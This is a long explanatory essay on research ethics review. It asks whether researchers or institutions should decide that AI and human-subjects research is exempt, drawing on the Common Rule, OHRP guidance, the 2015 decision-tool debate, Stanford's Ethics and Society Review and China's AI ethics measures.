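# Who decides that AI research is exempt from review: the researcher or the institution

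## What "exempt" means and who the rules say may decide

Research ethics review is the examination of a research plan, before work begins, by people who will not carry it out. In the United States, its main legal basis is the Common Rule, the federal policy on research with human subjects. Federal agencies first published the rule in 1991 and revised it in 2017, with general compliance required from January 2019. The reviewing committee is called an institutional review board, or IRB. Some research on people is exempt, meaning that it needs no IRB approval because it falls within a list of low-risk categories. The Common Rule does not specify who makes the exemption determination, which is the decision that a particular project fits a category. Anyone who sets up review for artificial intelligence research will also have to settle who makes that decision.

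A graduate student might want to fine-tune a small open language model, one whose weights anyone may download, by training it further on public text, and then have twenty volunteers rate its answers. Depending on details the student may not think important, this project can fall into any of four categories under the rules.

### Four outcomes for one project

The student's project may not be human subjects research. HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the Common Rule as the Department of Health and Human Services applies it, defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator obtains or uses. The training text raises no difficulty if it really is public, because information counts as private only where people could reasonably expect that nobody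 was recording them or that what they gave would not become public. The volunteers are a harder case, because the student interacts with them but may not obtain information about them. If the student keeps only a score for each answer, the information is arguably about the model. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, report that IRBs such as the one at Stanford, where they work, take this view when the research topic is an algorithm and not human behavior. If the student also asks how far each volunteer trusted the answers, the volunteers become part of the topic.

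That question makes the project human subjects research, but very probably exempt. Exempt research is excused from most of the rule's other requirements. According to *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review* (Walch-Patterson, 2020), it needs no research consent procedure under the regulations, no approval of later changes and no annual review.

If the student falsely tells the volunteers that a human expert wrote the answers, the exemption for behavioral experiments doesn't apply unless the volunteers agreed beforehand to being misled. Without that agreement, the project needs a board's approval, probably through expedited review, a lighter process in which the board's chair or an experienced member reviews the study alone. Expedited review is available for types of research on a list the department publishes, provided the risk is minimal, meaning no greater than people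 ordinarily face in daily life or routine examinations. The single reviewer can approve the study or ask for changes but cannot reject it.

Finally, suppose the volunteers are patients being treated for depression and the model gives them advice about it. The risk may then be more than minimal. If it is, the full board has to review the study at a meeting attended by a majority of its members, including at least one whose main concerns are nonscientific. The study is approved only if a majority of the members present vote for it.

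The fine-tuning is identical in all four versions. Only the student's dealings with the volunteers have changed.

### The exempt categories that matter for computing

The Common Rule has eight exempt categories, and three of them cover most of what computing researchers do with people and their data.

Surveys, interviews, educational tests and the observation of public behavior form one category. A study that consists only of such interactions is exempt if it meets any one of three conditions:

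- the investigator records the information in such a way that nobody can readily tell whose it is;
- disclosure of the answers could not reasonably expose people to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation;
- the information is identifiable, and an IRB has carried out what the rule calls a limited review.

The student's rating form fits the category easily if all twenty volunteers are adults. For children, the category covers only educational tests and observation in which the investigator takes no part, so including even one seventeen-year-old undergraduate would usually disqualify the study.

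Benign behavioral interventions, which the 2017 revision added, are experiments in which the researcher does something to people as well as asking them questions. The subjects must be adults who agree in advance. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to cause significant lasting harm, and the investigator must have no reason to think that the subjects will find it offensive or embarrassing. The same three conditions on identity and disclosure apply. HHS gives as examples playing an online game, solving puzzles under different levels of noise, and deciding how to divide a small sum of cash with someone else. *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), from SACHRP, the committee that advises HHS on protecting research subjects, describes the exemption as meant for research to which IRB review would probably add little protection.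 A study in which adults talk to a chatbot and then solve puzzles seems to fit. But "harmless" and "offensive" call for judgment, and a researcher who reads unfiltered model output every day may be a poor judge of what a volunteer will find offensive.

Secondary research, which uses information that someone collected for another purpose, is exempt if the identifiable private information is publicly available. It is also exempt if the investigator records the information so that nobody can readily identify the subjects, does not contact them and does not try to re-identify them. Two other exemptions cover health data under medical privacy law and certain data that the government holds. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains that data nobody can readily tie to a person is outside the rule altogether.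 Much training data is either exempt or outside the rule on one of these grounds. The report adds that some commentators think the definition of "identifiable" is too weak now that AI makes re-identification easier, and that policymakers may want to consider whether the rule protects people well enough when researchers build AI applications from their private data.

Limited IRB review, also added in 2017, is narrower than its name suggests. For surveys and behavioral interventions, the reviewer checks only whether there are adequate provisions to protect subjects' privacy and keep their data confidential. The reviewer doesn't weigh risks against benefits, and one board member can do the review. Two further exempt categories, for storing and reusing identifiable data under broad advance consent, require a version of the same check. Walch-Patterson, writing from a hospital's research protection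 office, found little detail in the final rule about what counts as "adequate" and no guidance to fill the gap. If a protocol's confidentiality provisions are thin, a reviewer could reasonably either move it up to expedited review or ask the researcher for more and then exempt it.

### Who makes the determination

Some exempt research requires limited review, which only an IRB can perform. For other exempt research, the rule doesn't specify who decides. The guidance comes from a question-and-answer page by the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that interprets and enforces the rule. The page cites the exemptions by their pre-revision section number, but its advice still applies because the revised rule doesn't specify who decides either.

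OHRP says the regulations do not specify who may decide that research is exempt. It recommends that institutions not give investigators the authority to make that decision independently about their own research, because of the potential for conflict of interest. For example, a student who wants to start a study on Monday would be deciding whether that is allowed.

According to OHRP, the regulations do not require anyone other than the investigator to take part in deciding whether research is exempt. They do require accurate determinations, so that research that is not exempt reaches an IRB. Institutions may choose their own procedures, and OHRP expressly accepts a variety of arrangements, as long as the determinations are accurate.

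OHRP says an institution could use that freedom by writing a checklist for certain exempt categories, with yes-or-no questions that an investigator can easily answer. Some combinations of answers would clearly establish that the study is exempt. The researcher would file the completed checklist and supporting documents with the appropriate office, then begin at once without waiting for anyone to read them. A web form could serve the same purpose.

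This probably doesn't conflict with the advice against independent determinations, which most likely means determinations that researchers make without institutional safeguards. OHRP sees two weaknesses in a researcher's own judgment, the conflict of interest and a lack of detailed knowledge of the regulations, but it allows that an institution may be able to build in protections against both. A checklist deals fairly well with the lack of knowledge, because the people who wrote the questions have already interpreted the law and the researcher supplies only facts. It deals less well with the conflict of interest, because a researcher in a hurry can shade a fact as easily as a legal conclusion, and a filed record deters this only if someone may later read it. OHRP writes that the key issue is whether such procedures lead to correct determinations, but it cites no evidence on this and does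 not vouch for them.

It also advises that whoever decides should have enough information to decide correctly. The record should show which exempt category the study fell under, and auditors should be able to see it. The institution's policy should identify who is responsible, by name, role or position. Because changes can take a study out of its exempt category, investigators should consult the institution whenever they are unsure whether a planned change would leave the study exempt.

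An institution can therefore require institutional determination, in which someone other than the researcher confirms the exemption before work starts. Most institutions came to do this. An institution can also allow self-certification, in which the researcher declares the project exempt and may begin, usually after filing a record. An intermediate option is a decision tool, a fixed set of questions whose answers yield either "exempt" or "send for review". The department proposed to supply a federal tool in 2015 and then dropped the idea.

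HHS makes the final decision on whether a study it conducts or supports is exempt, and under the current rule the head of each participating department has final judgment on whether an activity is covered. Anyone who makes an exemption determination is therefore partly predicting what the department would conclude if it reviewed the question.

### What review AI research faces now

These rules cover only people who take part in research and people whose data researchers use. Under the criteria for approval in the HHS regulations, an IRB should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the new knowledge among the risks it weighs. A board reviewing the student's project could ask whether the volunteers will have to read disturbing text and whether the student stores their names safely, but it could not properly ask what happens if the fine-tuning removes the model's safeguards and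 the student posts the result online. If the student replaces the volunteers with another program that scores the answers, the board has nothing to review, even though the model is no safer.

Other bodies consider these wider harms, but unevenly. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and the Association for Computational Linguistics began to request a statement on ethical or societal impact with each paper. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) cites studies in which authors often opted out or wrote very little. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a statement attached to a finished paper also comes too late to change the experiment. Some companies run their own programs, and Microsoft Research has had one since 2013 that considers effects on communities and societies as well as on individuals. But most of the checklists and consultations available to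 AI developers are voluntary.

Funders have more leverage, because they can ask about ethics issues before the work begins. Under Horizon 2020, a past research program of the European Union, every applicant filled in an ethics checklist, and only those who declared an issue had to add an ethics annex. But the applicant's answer was not final. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* reports that European Research Council staff looked over the proposals that raised no immediate issue and decided which needed full screening by outside experts.

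The best documented arrangement for AI research is Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which began in 2020. Researchers who win a grant from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) cannot draw the money until they have completed the review. They attach a statement of about a page to their proposal, describing the project's risks to society and how they will address them. HAI first chooses the proposals it would like to fund. A faculty panel from fields including computer science, medicine and philosophy then reads those proposals and responds with further risks or stronger remedies. Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, which gives applicants their instructions, describes the panel as a coach, not a reviewer. If the panel and the researchers cannot agree, HAI's leadership decides.

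In its first year, the panel handled 41 proposals. It went back to the researchers at least once on every large proposal and on 29 percent of the smaller seed grants. Of the researchers who took part in the evaluation, 58 percent felt that the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Few researchers answered, so the 58 percent figure is imprecise; Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 37 to 77 percent. The respondents were also judging a process they had to complete before receiving their grants, although the interviewers came from outside the panel and the funding program.

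By November 2024, the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million, and deliberate misuse by others had come up as a risk in 61 percent of HAI projects, according to Stanford HAI (2024). One team planned an algorithm to predict the toxicity of new chemicals. Using the examples in the statement's instructions, the researchers recognized on their own that someone could use it to find poisons. They offered to publicize the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it, but this first response was too weak, and the panel pressed them for more. The researchers later came back for further guidance.

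ESR is still in use. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* call, which closed on August 18, 2026, required an ESR statement and listed the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria. But ESR covers few projects. Stanford HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026) announced in April that 29 of the 272 competing teams had won grants. ESR also has no exempt category, so every proposal that HAI means to fund goes through it. This is feasible for a few dozen grants a year but would hardly be feasible for every fine-tuning run at a university. The panel also doesn't review the work of graduate students who have no HAI grant.

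The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have no general legal requirement to review machine learning experiments as such before they begin. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025), which describes how Oxford reconsidered its procedures, explains that the EU's AI Act does not directly cover scientific research and that the UK has preferred voluntary guidelines.

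China is the main exception. Its 2023 measures on science ethics, translated by a Georgetown University research center in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, already required review of AI models that can manipulate public opinion and of highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger life. On April 3, 2026, ten government departments issued trial measures specifically for AI. According to the unofficial English version in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), universities, companies and other bodies doing AI work must set up ethics committees, and the person in charge of a project within the scope of the measures must apply to the committee. If the risks are no higher than those of daily life, two or more members may handle the case by a simplified procedure. The measures cover only activities that "may pose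 ethical risks or challenges" to such things as human dignity, public order, health or the environment. Since the project's head has to apply, the researcher seems to be the first to judge whether a project is covered.

Outside China, who should decide that an AI project is exempt is still partly a design choice for any university, funder or company that wants a review system. The human subjects rules can inform that choice because institutions have long tried the alternatives under them.

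### Two ways to get it wrong

A wrongly exempted project is one that should have been reviewed but went ahead as exempt. In the student's case, this would happen if the form read "adults only" but one volunteer was seventeen. A needless referral is the opposite error, in which a project that meets the conditions for exemption is sent for review. At a March 2024 workshop described by Kerasidou and colleagues, some of the Oxford researchers and committee members worried about this kind of excess. They thought that committees might treat AI projects too strictly because they were new, and that the mere presence of AI in a proposal should not determine how closely a committee looks at it.

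Both terms depend on what the review regime is for. If the student's public text were a collection of methods for growing dangerous pathogens, and no volunteers took part, the Common Rule would not apply, so letting the project proceed would not misapply it. The project would be wrongly exempted only under a regime that covers hazards from the model itself.

Unnecessary delays are also easier to notice than mistaken exemptions. A researcher who waits six weeks for a letter confirming what the regulations already made clear will complain. A wrongly exempted project usually draws no complaint because nobody outside the research team has looked at it. The mistake is discovered only if harm follows or someone checks the records.

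Error rates alone are also not enough to compare arrangements. Suppose, as an invented example, that a university has 1,000 projects a year, 20 of which should be reviewed. A procedure that misjudges 10% of the projects that need review and 10% of those that don't will wrongly exempt 2 and needlessly refer 98. If the university instead sends all 1,000 to a board that makes no mistakes, it will wrongly exempt none but needlessly refer 980.

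## The case for having the institution decide

At most US institutions, researchers can't start an exempt project until someone else agrees that it is exempt. Defenders of this arrangement know that it delays harmless work, but they think researchers are badly placed to judge, because a researcher gains from a quick exemption, often doesn't know the exemption categories well, and may no longer notice the risks of everyday methods. Some add that researchers learn from talking to review staff, or that institutions should have the chance to prevent mistakes they will be blamed for. Federal agencies heard all of these arguments between 2011 and 2017, when they tried to loosen the arrangement.

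### The plan for a federal decision tool

The agencies' first idea, in 2011, was to have researchers register a study by filing a brief form with an institutional office and then start work. The office could choose some forms for review. The agencies wanted to discourage institutions from examining every form in depth, before or after the study began, but would have required audits of a small share of the studies. They also acknowledged that the custom of having someone other than the researcher confirm an exemption had no basis in the rule itself.

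Few people liked registration. Several institutions replied that researchers already had to submit exempt studies, that an IRB administrator typically checked them without the full board, and that a new form would only add work. Researchers with exempt studies objected to any new burden. Some commenters worried about investigators deciding alone, while others would have accepted it if the IRB knew the investigator well and the work clearly fit an exempt category.

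In September 2015, the agencies published a different plan in the Federal Register. It would give institutions two ways to decide whether a study was exempt. A person who knew the exemption categories and had enough information about the study could decide, much as before. Alternatively, someone at the institution, including the investigator, could enter facts about the study into a federal decision tool and rely on the result. Each institution would choose whether to accept the tool and who could use it. The agencies did not expect institutions to let investigators decide about their own research without the tool, because of the conflict of interest.

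The tool came with a legal safe harbor. If the information entered was accurate, federal agencies would presume that the tool's result was an appropriate determination. The agencies hoped this would persuade institutions to let researchers use the tool and start their studies sooner. The institution or its IRB would have to keep a record of each exemption, including the study's name, the investigator and the exemption category, but a saved copy of the tool's output would be enough. For most exempt categories, the agencies proposed to state explicitly that the Common Rule gave IRBs no authority to review or disapprove the research.

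The 2015 plan did not require audits. The agencies conceded that it therefore did not address the concern that investigators have a conflict of interest when they supply the tool's inputs, and they asked the public whether investigators could manipulate their answers to get an exemption.

Nobody could test this because the tool did not exist. Julie Kaneshiro, then OHRP's deputy director, said in *Changes to Common Rule would change exemptions* that the government would not build it until there was a final rule.

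### Interest, expertise and conversation

Alan Stockdale, who chaired the IRB at the Education Development Center in Massachusetts, predicted in *Changes to Common Rule would change exemptions* that a small number of researchers would find a way to make their work come out exempt when it shouldn't. Ivor Pritchard, a senior adviser at OHRP, agreed that this was a concern and said the tool would have to be hard to game.

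COGR (2015), an association of 190 research universities, was less concerned about lying, pointing out that deliberately false answers also produce a wrong result in a full IRB review. That is a fair reply about dishonesty, but a conflict of interest can sway honest researchers too. A student who has already booked twenty volunteers, and who is unsure whether an unpleasant model output counts as "harmless", can choose the convenient answer without stating anything false. A reviewer with no stake in the schedule might ask to see the output.

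Investigators may lack the expertise to apply the exemption categories. Some commenters thought the proposed categories were so nuanced that even experienced IRB staff might struggle with them, and that investigators would need substantial guidance just to enter the right facts. In *Unpacking the NPRM*, a post for the research ethics organization PRIM&R, Hurley and Avrakotos (2015) reported doubts that anyone could build a working tool, since nobody had done so in the decades since the first regulations. They also quoted Celia Fisher, director of an ethics center at Fordham University, who opposed relying only on investigators' judgment unless institutions also had to provide more training in research ethics. Otherwise, Fisher wrote, participants would "serve as guinea pigs for a rush to modernization". More training would presumably meet this objection, whoever made the determination.

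Stockdale's own example of a confusing category doesn't fit the argument well. One exemption covers research in "commonly accepted educational settings". Researchers tend to take this to mean schools, but Stockdale's office would sometimes count a library, and it generally read the category more liberally than researchers did. If the researchers who misunderstood the rule had made the decision themselves, they would have sent exempt work for review. Poor knowledge of the categories can cause needless referrals as easily as wrongly exempted projects.

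Some cases are also clear enough to decide without an expert. When commenters complained that the new category of benign behavioral interventions was vague, the agencies admitted that some cases would be debatable, but thought that a substantial number of studies would plainly fit and that the conditions were not difficult to understand. One research university feared that the category would let through studies like Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving other people electric shocks. The agencies answered that such studies obviously would not qualify, because the investigators had reason to think some subjects would find them offensive or embarrassing. This answer assumes that investigators will admit to having such a reason.

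Another argument for having the institution decide is that researchers then talk to its staff, which can help even when they are right that their project is exempt. Most of the research that came through Stockdale's office was exempt, and researchers still came back with questions about consent. Stockdale would tell them that they were exempt but could discuss the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles behind the US rules, and what might be reasonable for their project. Stockdale feared that with an online tool, researchers would "go off to a website, say, 'I'm exempt,' and then go away." A large research organization also argued to the agencies that conversations with IRB officers lead to safer decisions and that investigators might not learn from a tool how complicated the categories are.

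An institution could offer these conversations without making the decision itself, and Stockdale expected some investigators to ask for help even if they didn't have to. Requiring an institutional decision mainly affects the investigators who wouldn't ask. Whether that justifies making everyone else wait depends on how long they wait. One large university told the agencies that well-designed oversight of exempt research should take minimal time, while other commenters complained of long waits for a determination.

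### Who answers for a mistake

COGR said in its comments that federal agencies hold institutions responsible for exemption determinations. It warned that the safe harbor would protect an institution only if the investigator had completed the tool accurately, and probably would not protect either of them from third-party lawsuits. A university that let investigators decide would therefore be responsible for judgments that nobody else there had seen.

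COGR asked that institutions not be accountable for unintended outcomes to the extent that they had no part in the process, and it wanted more emphasis on the investigator's responsibility. Liability and the decision would then stay together, but both could move to the investigator. The same argument could also support leaving the decision with the institution. COGR supported a federal tool in theory, provided that all the agencies agreed on one, research administrators helped develop it, and institutions and investigators validated it. It described an earlier pilot, the Exempt Wizard, as promising but not extensively tested.

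A further difficulty is that an institution that makes the determination is answerable for every project it wrongly exempts, while most of the cost of a needless referral falls on the researcher. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewing a doubtful project costs the institution $200 in staff time and the researcher $1,800 in delay. If the project needs review and doesn't get it, the institution pays for $100,000 in damage that review would certainly have prevented. Review costs $2,000 in total, so it is worthwhile when the chance that the project needs it is above 2 percent. An institution that counts only its own $200 will insist on review above 0.2 percent, so it will also review projects between 0.2 and 2 percent, where the total cost is more than the expected benefit.

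Liability therefore encourages the institution to be cautious rather than accurate. Researchers have the opposite incentive, because they bear the $1,800 cost and may never pay any of the $100,000. A safe harbor that cut the institution's exposure to $10,000 would raise its threshold in this example to 2 percent. In practice, the incentive toward caution can be weaker. Stockdale's liberal reading of "educational settings" shows that a review office can be more willing to exempt a study than the person who proposed it.

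### The comments and the 2017 rule

The 2015 proposal drew more than 2,100 comments, about 280 of them on exemption determinations. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2017), these 280 split roughly in half for and against. The split doesn't reveal much about whether people wanted investigators to decide, because a large majority felt unable to respond adequately without seeing the proposed tool, and many supporters made their support depend on seeing it. SACHRP, whose comments HHS published, was in favor if the tool proved effective and reduced administrative work, but found it difficult to judge something that didn't exist yet. One commenter argued that the agencies could not lawfully finish the rule until they had published the tool and several other missing documents for comment.

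Others doubted that their own institution would allow the tool until it was shown to work. A large academic center thought that institutions serving vulnerable people might do better to have an independent expert look at each proposal.

The final rule, published in January 2017, dropped the tool "at this time". It also dropped the proposed duty to document exemptions and left institutions free to choose how to make determinations. The agencies accepted that people had found it hard to comment on a tool they could not examine. They still believed that a well-designed, tested and validated tool could offer a quick way to decide whether research was exempt, and they promised to keep exploring one. If they developed it, they would publish a separate notice and ask for comments.

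Those who wanted institutions to decide therefore kept the arrangement they favored, but the agencies did not endorse their argument. The agencies did not find that investigators were too conflicted or too ignorant to use a tool, or adopt a rule against letting investigators decide.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, has a short online questionnaire, the *Decision Tool*, that helps users work out whether their research involves human subjects and whether it may be exempt. It cannot do what the 2015 tool was meant to do, because NIH warns users not to treat it as the sole determination of exemption. Interest in lighter rules has continued. In September 2025, the National Academies published *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies*. Seger (2025), in *NASEM Releases Report on Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies*, counted 53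 options in the report, some of them on the oversight of research with human subjects. The report gives pros and cons for each option but does not rank them, and the options are suggestions to policymakers rather than proposed rules.

### Surveys and interviews

For some research, the agencies' 2015 proposal went further than a tool. It would have excluded many surveys, interviews, educational tests and observations of public behavior from the Common Rule altogether. Investigators would have concluded on their own that a study was outside the rule, and would not have been expected to have that conclusion reviewed or recorded.

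About 80 comments discussed this exclusion. The agencies had asked whether it was reasonable to rely on investigators' own determinations, and most of those who answered thought that investigators should not be solely responsible. The Federal Register notice of the final rule mentions one commenter who felt strongly that investigators should be allowed to decide. Opinion was much less evenly divided on this question than on the tool, but the agencies did not report how many people answered it.

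SACHRP and many research universities objected because, in their experience, investigators had trouble with the judgments that the category requires, such as whether disclosing someone's answers could expose that person to criminal or civil liability. Many commenters added that something that seems innocuous to a researcher could do real harm to others. The argument that people underrate familiar risks applies well to surveys. Someone who has asked about drug use in hundreds of interviews may come to think of the answers as data, while a participant's employer would see them very differently. Another commenter worried that investigators would wrongly assume that people knew they were taking part in research or being recorded.

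Some people thought that letting investigators decide for themselves whether their research was exempt might work in certain cases or for certain groups, but that results would vary too much to allow it generally. One suggested a screening system to check whether investigators were deciding correctly.

This testimony shows what review offices believe about researchers, but it doesn't establish that the offices judge risk better than researchers do. Much of it comes from institutions that have an interest in defending their own procedures. A professional organization of psychologists, commenting on a related proposal, argued that IRBs often misunderstand and overstate psychological risks. Other commenters thought the Common Rule added little protection in surveys and interviews.

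In the final rule, the agencies exempted these studies rather than excluding them. They also required limited review by an institution's IRB for the exempt studies in which disclosure could do the most damage. For the rest, they again let the institution choose who decides.

### What institutions require now

Institutions mostly used that freedom to carry on as before. Evans, a medical writer who covered the new rule in 2017, asked William Riley, a federal official responsible for behavioral and social research, whether researchers could now treat some categories as exempt by default. Riley answered that submitting such studies to the IRB was still standard practice, and that "IRBs still need to determine that it is exempt." He described the practice accurately, but the rule itself does not say who must make the determination.

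Some campus policies turn the conflict of interest argument into a rule. Under the University of Nevada, Reno's *566. Exempt Review and Approval*, neither the researcher alone nor anyone else with a conflict of interest in the research may make the determination. Reviewers use a worksheet and also check the project against medical and educational privacy law and state requirements to report abuse and communicable diseases. These checks are a practical reason for having the institution decide, because a project can be exempt from the Common Rule and still break another law, and a researcher who checks only whether the project is exempt may not find out.

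Researchers at the University of Oregon begin with a self-assessment tool, but the compliance office verifies the result and makes the final determination. The university's *Exempt Review Changes* says the office will continue to issue determinations "at this time" because of OHRP's advice. The *Exempt Self Assessment Tool Instructions* forbid researchers to start until the office has documented the exemption. This requirement goes beyond OHRP's advice, which leaves room for letting researchers file a checklist and begin.

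NIH follows the same practice with its own scientists. Its *Guideline for Investigator Responsibilities When Conducting Exempt Research* (March 25, 2026) lists what investigators must do after the IRB office gives them a written determination.

### How far the arguments carry over to AI

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review provides direct evidence from AI research that conversation with reviewers helps. The chemical toxicity team already knew its work could be misused, but it still benefited when the faculty panel pushed it for a better response to that danger. But the panel does not decide exemptions, so the case supports consultation more than it supports institutional control over who may skip review.

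The conflict of interest argument applies to AI research by analogy. Commenters on the Common Rule were thinking of an investigator who didn't want to delay a survey. An AI team that expects a rival to publish or release first may lose far more by waiting, so its judgment of its own work should, if anything, be less reliable. But the institution may also want to be first. If a company's review office answers to the executives who set the release date, moving the decision from the team to the office removes little of the pressure. Nevada's policy would help because it disqualifies anyone with a conflict of interest, and at a small AI company that might be nearly everyone.

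The argument from expertise is weaker for AI research than for IRB review. IRB staff can claim to know the exempt categories better than researchers do because the categories have existed for decades and the staff apply them every week. Most institutions have no settled list of exempt machine learning experiments. The researcher will probably also understand the model better than the office does, at least at first. An office could build expertise by seeing many projects, but it would have to make its first decisions without it.

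The liability argument depends on a legal duty that mostly doesn't exist yet. Where no law requires review of machine learning experiments, an institution has no legal duty to decide which ones are exempt, although someone harmed by the work might still sue. If the institution sets up its own review and clears a project that later does damage, it will be on record as having cleared it. This could make it overcautious, or reluctant to set up review at all.

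Some hazards of AI research may be visible only to a person who sees several projects together, which may give institutions a further reason to be involved, one that the human subjects debate hardly touched. Suppose that one student at a university publishes a cheap way to remove safeguards from open models, another compiles a clean dataset of laboratory protocols, and a third connects a language model to automated lab equipment. Each could honestly report that the project, taken alone, gives nobody a dangerous new ability. A person who read all three descriptions might notice that the results could be combined. This argument extends the case for institutional review, and the comments on the Common Rule provide no evidence for it.

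It also supports collecting project descriptions in one place, which is a weaker requirement than making every researcher wait to start. An office that gave each of the three forms to a different administrator would probably miss the connection. The registration system of 2011 would have let all three students start immediately and still put their forms in the same office, where someone could have read them together.

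## The case for letting researchers certify their own work

Supporters of self-certification argue that researchers who read the exemption categories correctly should be able to start work without asking, because the Common Rule does not require anyone else to confirm most exemptions. They also argue that the people who wrote the exemptions expected this, and that universities abandoned the idea after a 1995 letter of advice. The historian Zachary Schrag has traced that change through memos in the government's archives. He is also an advocate who co-wrote a report urging regulators to withdraw the advice, so it helps to separate what the documents establish from what he concludes.

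### What the drafters expected

In March 1979, lawyers at the federal health department proposed to exempt several kinds of low-risk research from its human subjects rules. They explained that their draft did not "require any independent approval of a researcher's conclusion" that the work was exempt, according to Schrag's *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research* (2009). They had considered that some researchers might abuse this, but a further check would add burdens, and they thought it might differ little from the review they were trying to remove.

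The memo is good evidence of what those lawyers intended, but they did not control the final text. They wanted to exempt almost all surveys and interviews, and Charles McCarthy, who ran the department's Office for Protection from Research Risks (OPRR), successfully opposed them. Their explanation of who would decide whether a study was exempt never appeared in the Federal Register, so the department's January 1981 rule left the question open.

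The 1981 exemptions were still broad. A survey or interview study lost its exemption only if the records identified the subjects, the answers could harm them legally or financially, and the questions dealt with sensitive behavior such as drug use. The department announced that its exemptions would put most social science projects outside the regulations. That is hard to reconcile with a duty to submit each of those projects to a board.

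Some IRB chairs soon imposed such a duty anyway. In 1983 Richard Louttit of the National Science Foundation, who had helped draft the 1981 rule, called their policies "contradictory". He thought the principal investigator and an institutional official could judge well enough what was exempt in grant proposals. In 1988 the assistant secretary for health suggested that an institution complied whether the decision belonged to the official who signed a federal form, the principal investigator, or the IRB chair.

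The supporters are therefore right that researchers did not have to ask an IRB. There is weaker evidence that everyone expected researchers to decide alone, since even Louttit mentioned a second person.

The decision also became harder. In 1991 the agencies removed the condition about sensitive behavior and added damage to reputation as a ground for losing the exemption. One commenter had objected that "reputation" was too subjective to define in practice. After 1991, researchers applying the exemption had to make a vaguer judgment than the drafters of 1981 had in mind. More researchers had to make it, too, because McCarthy's office had encouraged universities to promise to apply the federal standards even to research without federal money.

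### The 1995 letter

On May 5, 1995, OPRR's director, Gary Ellis, wrote to institutional officials and IRB chairs about exempt research. HHS still publishes the letter and marks its guidance on exemptions as in effect. Ellis wanted every institution to have a clear policy on who decides whether research is exempt, and wanted the people who decide to know the regulations well. He advised that investigators "should not have the authority to make an independent determination" and should check with the IRB "or other designated authorities" before starting a study and when changing it.

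This was advice, and it did not reserve the decision for an IRB, so a university could have designated department heads to make it. But Ellis also told institutions that they could review all their research, exempt or not, and that expedited review of exempt studies was acceptable because it exceeded the minimum. A cautious administrator would have learned from the letter that extra review carried no regulatory risk, while leaving the decision to investigators went against official advice. Ellis also asked institutions that had broad agreements with the government to state in them whether and how they reviewed exempt research, which could turn a local habit into a written commitment.

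Schrag traces the advice to a sense among OPRR's staff that some institutions were misreading the exemptions. He cites an e-mail from Joan Porter, whom Ellis had named as the contact for questions. The office presented no evidence that misreading was common. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), which published the report that Schrag co-wrote, suspects a different cause. Its *IRB Final Report* of March 2013 links the letter to public anger over 1993 newspaper reports about old government radiation experiments on people. Porter's recollection is better evidence of the office's motive, but on either account nobody had counted researchers' mistakes. When the agencies reconsidered the advice in 2011, they wrote that it "appears to slow research without adding significant protection to subjects".

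A 2012 post from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center observed that nearly all institutions barred researchers from deciding that their own projects were exempt, and called the restriction prudent.

### How confirming an exemption becomes a review

Suppose the student with the fine-tuned model and twenty volunteers is at Ohio State, where investigators may not make their own determinations. Staff can't tell from the words "rating study" whether the model's answers are harmless or whether the volunteers are anonymous, so they need a description. Ohio State asks for a full protocol, with the study's objectives, background, detailed plan and method of analysis. Each of these might matter to the exemption, but a description that includes them all is effectively an application. According to Carthage College's *Overview of Revised Exemption Categories*, researchers there use the standard IRB application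 to make a case for exemption.

Someone who reads a complete protocol will notice things that have no bearing on the exemption, such as a clumsy recruitment e-mail, and a conscientious reader will probably mention them. Ohio State's staff can return a request as incomplete or unclear, and they can also disapprove it. They also have an extra standard to apply, because the university normally requires consent whenever researchers interact with participants, although the federal regulations impose no consent procedure on exempt research.

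IRBs often request changes to the proposals they review. An older AAUP report, *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research*, cites a study prepared for NIH in which boards rejected few proposals outright but approved fewer than 20 percent as submitted. The figure is not specific to exemption requests, which boards probably approve as submitted more often.

The student may not collect any data until the determination arrives, typically in about three weeks. If the first volunteers then misunderstand a question, the student needs a new submission to reword it, because Ohio State requires one for every revision except a change of personnel. The online system copies the old application, but the student still has to add a cover letter and submit everything again. If each submission took three weeks, a student who revised the study twice would wait nine weeks in total. A collaborator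 at another university would usually need that university's approval of the exemption too.

Scholarly associations have complained about most of these steps. While drafting *Regulation of Research on Human Subjects* (2012), an AAUP committee read 28 organizations' responses to the government's 2011 proposals. Many objected to needing approval for an exemption. Others objected that IRB review in general requires researchers to list every interview question in advance and to seek permission before any change of procedure. The committee had deliberately chosen fields with strong complaints, so the responses indicate what bothers researchers but not how many are bothered.

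An exempt study therefore differs little from one under expedited review. In both, one person reads an application, asks for changes and lets the work go ahead. Some institutions acknowledge this. Georgetown University's *Exempt Research* says such work is "not exempt from IRB submission". Notre Dame of Maryland University's *IRB Policies and Procedures Manual* (2025) calls "exempt" a confusing term for research that the IRB can review and approve without the full board. Under Methodist University's *Exempt from Continuing Institutional Review Board*, research is exempt only from continuing review, and only while the procedures stay the same.

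An office could avoid this by reading a one-page form and checking only whether the study fits an exempt category. But each extra question seems sensible to the person asking it, and the student's nine-week delay doesn't affect anyone in the office.

### How far practice exceeds the rule

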